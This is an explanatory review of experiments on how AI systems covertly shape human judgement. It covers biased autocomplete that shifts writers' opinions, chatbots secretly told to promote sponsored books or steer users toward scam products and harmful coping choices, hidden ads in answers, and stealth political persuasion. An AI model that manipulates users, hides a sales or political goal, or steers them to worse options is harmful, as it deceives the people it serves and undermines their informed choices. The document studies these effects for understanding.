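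Glickman and Sharot found no detectable increase in bias in a control group that saw other people's answers instead of the network's (50.6% before and 51.5% during). Those answers were only about 55% "more sad", so there was less bias to learn, and the result doesn't show that people resist bias from other people. What participants believed about the source also mattered. Their bias grew from block to block when they saw human answers but thought an AI had produced them. It also grew when they saw the network's answers but thought a person had produced them, though less than when they knew the source.

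In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and people underestimated how much it had influenced them. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so learning from an AI isn't harmful in itself.

In the experiment closest to hiring, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Before and after seeing some of these pictures, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures bore directly on the question participants then answered, which may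 explain why they had an effect while the search errors in Wang and colleagues' experiment had no detectable one.

Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop that can snowball, but they didn't train a second network on the newly biased answers to see whether the bias kept growing. They also don't know how long the effect lasts. Participants had only half a second to judge 12 faces, and people may rely less on an AI when they have the information they need.

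### Real applicants

Field evidence shows that human screeners are biased too. Abdullah and Orji describe a 1999 experiment in which one man telephoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, he got substantially fewer appointments when he spoke African American English or Chicano English. In a recent Toronto study, landlords' positive response rate was nearly 12 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. Wilson and colleagues cite an American experiment in which CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names.

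A biased model could therefore still be better than the person it replaces. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people without AI treated the races about equally, so any racial bias in the recommendations made their decisions worse. But those participants may have been fairer than real employers, because some CVs named a racial student group, which could have led them to suspect what the study was about. To find out whether a model helps or harms applicants, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without it at the same company.

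Even if a model and a recruiter were equally biased, the model could do more harm. Different recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant one recruiter rejects may do well with another. If many employers use the same model, it may put the same applicant at a disadvantage with all of them.

The best-known case from a real employer is an internal Amazon tool. Reuters reported in 2018 that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's club". Recruiters reportedly saw the tool's rankings but didn't rely on them alone, and the case doesn't show how many women lost an interview because of it.

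The studies of dialect give less direct evidence of real harm. Wilson and colleagues indicated race through names and student groups, so they didn't test whether reviewers would adopt a model's bias against a dialect. Few people write a CV in African American English, and those who ask a chatbot to polish one will probably get standard English back. The bias is more likely to matter where software judges how people normally talk or write, for example in transcripts of spoken interviews, messages to a landlord or an applicant's social media posts. Companies that use such software could test it with the same answers in both dialects, then check whether the scores differ and whether staff follow them.

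## Autocomplete that argues for one side

Autocomplete is less conspicuous than the recommendations in the hiring experiments, which participants knew came from an AI. Gmail, Outlook and other programs offer to finish a user's sentence, and once the user accepts the words, they look like the user's own. If all the suggestions on an issue lean the same way, people may write things they wouldn't otherwise have written, and may come to believe them.

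A single suggestion can be explicit and still be covert persuasion. In one experiment, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US constitution. As with the sponsored kettle, the participant could inspect the argument but not the assistant's instructions to argue only for that side.

### The social media experiment

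*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When they paused, a suggestion appeared letter by letter, and they could accept as many of its words as they liked. For some participants, hidden instructions told the model to explain why social media is good. For others, they told it to explain why social media is bad.

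Judges who read the posts found that people whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants who hurried relied on the suggestions most, but the effect persisted among those who took four to six minutes. Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model.

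The assistants also shifted writers' opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD, both smaller than the shift of about 0.5 SD in the posts.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before the task, and even these recollections leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 SD. Participants may have forgotten what they used to think. They may also have adjusted both answers to match what they had just written, in which case their real opinions changed less than the survey suggests.

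### The 2026 experiments

Four of the five researchers took part in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, also led the experiment on the animated chatbot that said men are better at maths. The study reports two experiments with plans registered in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail.

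In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before starting. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose. Answers ranged from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure".

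People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than unaided writers did. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. If the standard deviation was a little over one point, as is common on such scales, the assistant's effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the effect in 2023.

The half-point shift covered about 11% or 12% of the scale, which is four points long. That is close to the 10 points in 100 that Simon reports for open political persuasion by chatbots. The comparison is rough because the topics differed and people here could choose only whole numbers. Still, autocomplete doesn't look obviously weaker than open argument, at least when researchers measure opinions straight away.

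In the second experiment, the researchers supplied the missing baseline by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. GPT-4 made liberal suggestions on some topics and conservative ones on others. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's position, while unaided writers didn't move. Because the earlier answers were on record, faulty memory can't explain the shift.

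Few participants seemed to notice the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan adds that most denied it had influenced them. In 2023, people were more likely to notice the slant when it went against their views. About 30% of participants the assistant disagreed with said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those it agreed with. But the survey item combined balance and reasonableness, so someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no good way to answer it. These figures may therefore overstate how many people missed the bias.

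The 2023 result has little independent support. The 2026 experiments reproduce it with new topics and newer models, but with largely the same team and kind of task. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in co-writing, cites another experiment in which an assistant's suggestions, especially paragraph-long ones, influenced opinions.

### How writing could change an opinion

Older psychology research found that getting people to express a view can move them towards it. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons, and each would produce a somewhat different pattern.

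Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. An opponent of testing who has just written two paragraphs in its favour can relieve the discomfort by deciding that tests aren't so bad. If dissonance causes the shift, the shift should be largest in people who wrote against a view they already held.

According to self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. A participant with no firm opinion would reread the essay and conclude that they must support testing. This process involves no discomfort, and people with weak opinions should shift most.

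Biased scanning works through memory. Someone who spends five minutes on the case for testing has those reasons fresh in mind when they answer the survey question, and the reasons against it are harder to recall. This could happen even to people who never accepted a suggestion. The effect should fade as people forget the arguments.

Williams-Ceci says the experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations. The indirect evidence fits biased scanning slightly better. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted their views, although they had less reason to feel they had contradicted themselves. Someone who deliberately changes an answer to match an essay would also probably notice the essay's influence, but most participants denied being influenced.

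The suggestions may also have persuaded people by giving them an argument they hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the assistant affected what people wrote from their first sentence onwards instead of gradually persuading them. That is weak evidence, since one good argument can persuade someone at once. The 2026 experiment provides a better test. Its list of the model's arguments had less effect than autocomplete, so the arguments alone probably don't account for the full shift. But people read the list once, before they began writing, whereas autocomplete supplied a reason when they were looking for one. The difference could come from that timing and not from the act of writing.

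### Choosing what people write about

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to an assistant's suggestions as they write an essay. They had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant, then played back each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking.

Many participants said the suggestions interrupted their thinking. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one recalled. They considered whether they agreed with the suggested sentence instead of working out their own view, and they usually accepted it if they broadly agreed. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Two said that after a few sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

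Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant offered. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the theory that news organisations have more influence over which issues people think about than over their opinions on those issues.

The researchers then sorted the text from 1,291 of the 2023 sessions into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays by people who used it. Passages on that topic that people had typed themselves made up 7.5%. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by about four, which would raise a 20% chance to about 50%. The odds of writing about it in text that people typed themselves rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise a 20% chance to about 29%.

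Those odds probably exaggerate the assistant's influence. The model continued whatever people had written, so someone who had already mentioned loneliness was more likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't strictly establish causation. Comparing the groups gives stronger evidence because people were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers.

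### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of participants in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions also differed from those of unaided writers. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that this held across the topics. Williams-Ceci suggests that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough".

It may be, but these people chose to refuse the suggestions, so they aren't a random sample. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true in 2026, the refusers included many opponents of testing, and comparing them with all the unaided writers would make the shift look too small. But the refusers might also have included convinced supporters of testing who already had plenty to say, which could produce a gap without anyone having changed their mind. The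 second experiment recorded opinions in advance, which reduces this problem, though people who refuse suggestions could still differ from others in how easily they change their minds.

Writers can also respond to suggestions they don't accept. Bhat and colleagues interviewed one person who disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and wrote rebuttals to it, and another who rejected a suggestion but then put their own version of the idea into the essay. The software would not record either response as accepted text. To test the effect of exposure alone, researchers could show the suggestions to a randomly chosen group who can't insert them, then compare that group's opinions with those of people who can.

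### Why warnings failed

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither measure detectably reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

The researchers may have missed a small benefit. If they split the 1,097 people evenly into four groups (unaided, assistant only, warned and debriefed), each group had about 274 people. If the shift was again around 0.4 SD, a simple comparison of two groups that size would almost certainly detect the effect of a warning that removed the whole shift, but about four times in five it would miss the effect of one that removed a quarter. Using people's earlier answers would make a miss somewhat less likely.

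A warning about bias is also harder to act on than a warning about falsehood. People can discard a claim once they learn it is false, but when they learn that an assistant is one-sided, they still have its arguments in mind, and some of those may be good. To correct for the bias, they would have to think of the arguments the assistant left out. Science News likens one of the warnings to the general disclaimers on commercial chatbots, which don't help people do that.

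Warnings also had no reliable effect on how people treated AI-written drafts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote political paragraphs, then edited AI versions until these reflected their opinions. In one study of 669 writers, some first had to acknowledge a notice, for example that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. The notices did not reliably change how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own.

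Changing the design of the tool might work better. Bhat and colleagues propose showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and putting suggestions that introduce new ideas in a sidebar. Mor Naaman, who co-wrote both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. Both ideas are sensible, but neither study tested either one.

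### Bias in ordinary writing tools

The researchers deliberately gave these assistants a strong bias. In Jakesch and colleagues' 2023 study, judges found that 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. With a single hidden instruction, the model tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the team inserted another instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. Ordinary autocomplete may therefore mostly reinforce what a person has already begun to say.

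Studies of ordinary models do find distortions, though not always in the same direction. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, which used Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT models from 2025, readers judged people's opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped to write them. They also thought the writers 7.8 points more confident. The writers had edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs. But in Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. (If 10 in 100 essays were neutral without AI, that would mean about 17 with it.)

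The tasks may explain the difference. Röttger and colleagues gave the model each writer's position, which it could then state more forcefully. Someone who gives a model only the question may get a careful survey of both sides. Neither study shows whether the writers' own opinions changed, and neither found that the models pushed everyone towards the same side.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found a consistent bias when they asked nine models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The edited posts leaned towards gun control, for example, and against atheism. But the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, so a developer who only asked a model for its views would have missed the bias in its edits and might have expected the opposite.

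The study also comes closest to measuring a tool in public use. X has a button for getting Grok to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it from X's published instructions and ran it on 78 posts about abortion. The explanations supported the post's stance about 24 percentage points more often when the post was anti-abortion than when it favoured abortion rights (95% interval 9 to 38). The researchers could no longer detect the imbalance after they removed one guideline, an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". A single line of instructions can therefore create a political slant, whether or not the company intended one. But the button explains other people's posts, so these results aren't evidence about autocomplete.

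The researchers estimated how such tilts could affect a whole network using a mathematical model in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the posts they see. If everyone gives their original view a weight of 30% and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards its own position, the average opinion eventually shifts about 1.9 times as much as it would after a single round of edits. This happens because people absorb tilted posts and then write new ones that the AI tilts again. In simulations on real network data, the ratio reached 8.9. But the model assumes that people move towards what they read, so its results aren't evidence that they do.

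### What the shift is worth

In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues judged that the change in their participants' opinions was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. They also noted that people use real assistants repeatedly, which could strengthen even a weak bias. The 2026 study doesn't settle whether the effect lasts or builds up, because it too measured opinions only in the short term. An eight-week field experiment on hidden political persuasion, discussed below, had a different result.

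Even a lasting change of opinion isn't necessarily a harm. Someone who learns of a constitutional argument against the death penalty, and finds it convincing, may hold a better-informed view than before. It is objectionable, though, that the assistant concealed its purpose and left out the other side. Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to bypass someone's judgement as a harm in itself, but whether autocomplete bypasses judgement is still an open question. The failure of the warnings doesn't settle it, because people who knew about the bias and shifted anyway may have been unable to resist it, or may have weighed the arguments and found them good.

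Naaman worries about elections, and told Science News that changing the outcome of one would take "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But a shift of half a point on one issue, measured minutes after writing an essay about it, falls far short of a vote for a different candidate. Most voters care about several issues, many are loyal to a party, and few write essays on policy with an assistant that a single interest controls. The worry is more plausible for a referendum on an issue like felon voting, where the ballot question would be almost the same as the survey question. The new opinion would still have to last until polling day, despite everything else the voter reads and hears.

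## Assistants with a hidden sales goal

A shopping assistant with a sponsor can steer people much as a one-sided autocomplete does, but its effect is easier to measure because shopping ends in a definite choice. The invented kettle assistant listed the sponsor's product first and gave it the fullest description. An experiment with books suggests that the description matters far more than the position in the list.

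### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book, though the researchers later had to send them its price in cash. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored", so anyone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

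One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without disclosing this. The other four groups talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which recommended books in a row with the sponsored one first. The model gave one of these groups only the books' original descriptions, and it had instructions to persuade the other three to choose the sponsored books.

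| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made a difference of only 4 points, which could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

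The models wrote about 67 more words on sponsored books than on the others, and were much more likely to link them to the reader's stated tastes. They often attached warnings to the other books or described them in flat, unappealing terms. Outright false claims were rare. Readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations where the model talked down the alternatives. But the models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation, and some readers may have been easier to persuade whatever the model did.

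The setting probably made persuasion easier than it would be in a shop, where people spend their own money and can read reviews first. The books were free, and the researchers asked participants not to look them up elsewhere.

### Labels and concealment

Salvi and colleagues use "explicit" for the version that disclosed the promotion. Participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. The model's sales tactics were almost the same as in the unlabelled version, except that it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

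The disclosure roughly doubled the detection score, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A label probably helps a little, but it clearly doesn't cancel the effect of the sales pitch. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could have missed a smaller effect. The labelled and unlabelled versions were also tested in separate experiments two weeks apart, so the two groups of participants may have differed slightly.

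After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and those who had then named the books they thought were promoted. Each person's score was the proportion of those books that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Someone who saw the label but thought the advice was fair would therefore score zero, so the 35.1% scored by people who could see the labels isn't the share who noticed them.

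In the unlabelled persuasion version, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Telling the model to hide its intent reduced the share who reported bias to 14.6%. It also reduced sponsored choices by about 20 points, because the model praised the sponsored books less and described the others more fairly. Even so, the concealed version produced about 14 points more sponsored choices than placement alone.

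The second experiment randomly assigned people to a disclosed or a concealed version, and disclosed persuasion beat concealed persuasion by 15 points. This is one of the few direct comparisons of open and subtle steering with AI-written text. A company that cared only about immediate sales would have little reason to make its assistant subtle, but a company might do so to avoid complaints or regulators.

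### Whether people kept their choice

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models created "genuine conviction", since people who had been talked into their choice valued their book as much as people who hadn't.

The results suggest that participants liked the promoted books no less than the others. But about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, though the books cost $7.40 on average, so many of them can't have cared much about any book. People may be easier to steer when they care little about which item they get.

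The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, 3.2 points for placement in chat, and 1.2 points for search, which was too small to distinguish from no change. If 35 in 100 people kept their book at first, a 5-point fall means that about one in seven of them changed their minds. That average includes people whose book wasn't sponsored. In the unlabelled persuasion group, the figure would be closer to one in four if people had at first kept sponsored and other books equally often and only those with sponsored books changed their minds.

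Some participants may have objected to the trick rather than the book. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, who should already have known about the sponsorship. The researchers suggest that people learned more from the final explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, than from the labels. Participants also couldn't exchange their book for another one, so someone who now preferred a different novel but still valued the first at more than a dollar would have kept it.

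### When the promoted option is worse

Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random from lists of readers' favourites, so those books were no worse than the rest on average. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their assistants bad options to promote. They asked 233 people to imagine being someone who needed advice about either a purchase or an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

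One purchase was a fitness tracker, and only one of the four options suited the imaginary shopper's needs and budget. Another resembled an online scam, with a low price, few reviews and pre-orders only. A third had unnecessary features and cost too much, while the fourth looked cheap but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. For the emotional problems, the best option was to deal constructively with the situation, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

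Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative one earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the best one. A third assistant had the same rewards plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

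Sabour and colleagues counted how often a participant's preference switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the purchases. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one, which would reduce the difference from 33 points to about 27, still a large effect. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users*, a report on the later journal version, says that people chose poor options "five to eight times more often". Based on the percentages in the table, they did so two to three times as often, so the larger figures may be odds ratios.

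The neutral assistant also helped people. In the purchase tasks, 31.7% of preferences switched to the best option after a conversation with it, compared with 5.3% after one with the manipulative assistant. A user with a biased assistant can therefore get bad advice and also miss the good advice that an honest assistant would have given.

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. With about 39 people per group making three decisions each, the margin of error is at least 13 points either way, so a moderate benefit is possible. With the tactics, the effects on ratings were somewhat stronger for purchases and weaker for emotional problems. Akbulut and colleagues also found no significant difference in policy conversations when they told Gemini to use manipulative cues.

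Sabour and colleagues' comparison suggests that a capable model with a hidden goal doesn't need a list of manipulation tactics. Their conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm goes a little too far, because even the basic manipulative assistant knew the participant's personality scores and had instructions to consider the related vulnerabilities. The list may even have backfired. In the purchase tasks, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked when the assistant had the list, compared with 13.2% when it didn't. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful.

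Participants spent no money and made choices for an invented person, so they may have followed the assistant more readily than they would have with their own savings. The emotional results need even more caution, because a preference for venting after an imaginary quarrel doesn't show that anyone's mental health got worse.

### Advertisements inside the answer

A chatbot can also mention products when the user isn't shopping. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its replies based on the topic and what it had inferred about the user. They told 179 people that the study was about the chatbot's personality, then had them use it for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some got no advertisements, some got unlabelled ones, and some got advertisements in replies with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

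Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant said the chatbot "felt like it was just giving suggestions". About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it. Hardly anyone clicked on it, and more people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop.

People tended to rate replies with unlabelled advertisements as more helpful and credible than replies without any, at least when the chatbot used GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested. When the advertisements were labelled, people trusted the chatbot less. Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences mean little. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, it preferred the replies without advertisements in every category. A developer who relied on an AI judge might therefore expect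 users to dislike advertising that they would rate highly.

Once participants knew about the hidden advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. This is clear evidence that people object to it, but the researchers didn't test whether it sold anything. In a later article, *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), Tang and Shin report that many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions. People can overestimate or underestimate such effects. In the autocomplete experiments, most participants denied an influence that the researchers could measure.

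### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

The largest chatbot companies now sell ads, but not in the form these experiments tested. OpenAI began showing ads to American users in February 2026. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and had been used by over 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see them, and free users can turn them off if they accept lower usage limits.

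ChatGPT normally shows advertisements in a separate box below the answer. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the label from "Sponsored" to "Ad" in June. According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can't alter the answers, and the advertising runs on separate systems. The current conversation does help determine which advertisement appears, and past chats can too if the user allows it. OpenAI says it doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health or politics.

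Google labels the sponsored listings in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google was extending these listings to ten more countries in October and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes rows of sponsored phones and cases under successive answers. Google seems to be planning ads for its separate Gemini app next. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google was hiring someone to develop ads that draw on several messages in a chat.

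These formats are closest to the placement versions in the book experiment, where the promoted product came first but the model didn't argue for it. Those versions had little effect even without labels. The 61% figure would apply only if a company let sponsors influence the answer itself, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. Outsiders would find that claim hard to verify without access to the model's instructions.

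One newer format, "Sponsored Agents", is closer to the persuasion versions. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of it in September. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with a business's sponsored AI agent. The user has reason to expect a sales pitch. People in the labelled version of the book experiment did too, and more than half of them still chose a sponsored book. But someone who clicks on an advertisement is often interested already, and a single company's agent isn't presented as a neutral guide to the whole market.

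OpenAI reported in March that its pilot had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the advertisements. These findings are reassuring about how users feel, but they can't show whether users buy better or worse products. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study also trusted the chatbot more when they didn't recognise its advertising.

### When a steered purchase is a harm

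Advertisers often steer purchases, and some of those purchases leave the buyer better off. A steered purchase could count as a harm if the product is worse or more expensive, if the buyer loses money, or if the buyer would have refused it had they known the facts. The three studies tested different parts of this definition.

| Study | Worse or dearer product | Money lost | Rejected once informed |
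|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | No, sponsorship was random | No, the book was free | Partly, through the second offer of $1 |
| Sabour and colleagues | Yes, in imaginary cases | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues | No | No | Only opinions of the advertising |

Salvi and colleagues showed that an assistant can redirect a choice with a small real reward, and Sabour and colleagues showed that it can make a bad option look good. Neither experiment tested whether a shopper would resist a bad option that costs real money, so the two studies together don't show that hidden sales goals make people waste money.

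If a kettle assistant were as effective as the book assistant, it would move 34 more buyers in every 100 to the sponsor's kettle. If that kettle cost £5 more and was no better, those 34 buyers would lose £170 in total. If it was just as good and cost no more, only the maker of a rival kettle would lose money.

It is harder to establish whether an informed buyer would reject the choice, because "informed" could mean knowing about the sponsorship or also knowing about better alternatives. Salvi and colleagues told people that their book was sponsored, but not that another book would have suited them better. A better test would have people spend their own money, then tell them about both the sponsorship and the alternatives and let them exchange the product for any other for free. It would need a comparison group with an honest assistant, since some shoppers change their minds anyway.

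Even a weak effect could be serious for some products, such as weight-loss medicine, one of the purchases Sabour and colleagues invented.

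## Eight weeks of hidden political persuasion

A sponsored assistant can promote a product when a shopper asks for a kettle, but a chatbot with a hidden political aim has to wait for a relevant conversation, because many never touch on politics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much such a chatbot can change people's political views while they use it for whatever they like.

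Kalla registered the plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot built for the study. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's existing opinion without revealing that it had been instructed to. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

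Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, nearly 11 times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The smaller figure is rounded and could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so the true ratio between them could be as low as 14 to 1.

The hidden effect may also be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between them has a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. The effect could then lie between −0.05 and 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that range. Even 0.12 SD is a third of the open conversation's effect.

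### A weak argument or a rare one

Everyone in the open group had a conversation devoted to persuading them, whereas some people in the hidden group may never have mentioned the policy. The 0.034 SD effect is an average over the whole hidden group. If only one person in ten brought the policy up, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, it moved those who did by an average of 0.34 SD, almost as much as the open conversation did. If everyone brought it up, hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of open persuasion.

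Comparing people who raised the policy with the modified chatbot to people who raised it with the unmodified one would show how the hidden argument affected those who encountered it. Some people with the unmodified chatbot must have raised the policy too, and the two chatbots should have behaved alike until the subject first came up. Comparing people who raised the policy with people who didn't would be misleading, since those who discuss economics with a chatbot probably differ from those who don't.

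The average is the right figure for estimating how far a secretly political chatbot would shift its users' views, but not for judging whether a subtle argument is weaker than an open one. Kalla's conclusion concerns the effect on users. Survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations, which chatbots can't force people into.

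### What open argument can do

Those survey experiments have found large effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. People who talked to GPT-4o moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale, while people who only read a 200-word message it had written moved about 7. The gap was slightly larger with GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the shift.

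The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

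*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine, but their partner argued openly.

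Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had by then received extra coaching. It still moved people by nearly 10 points. A hidden persuader that slips a short argument into an answer about something else would be less persuasive, but this evidence suggests that brevity alone shouldn't make an argument ten times weaker.

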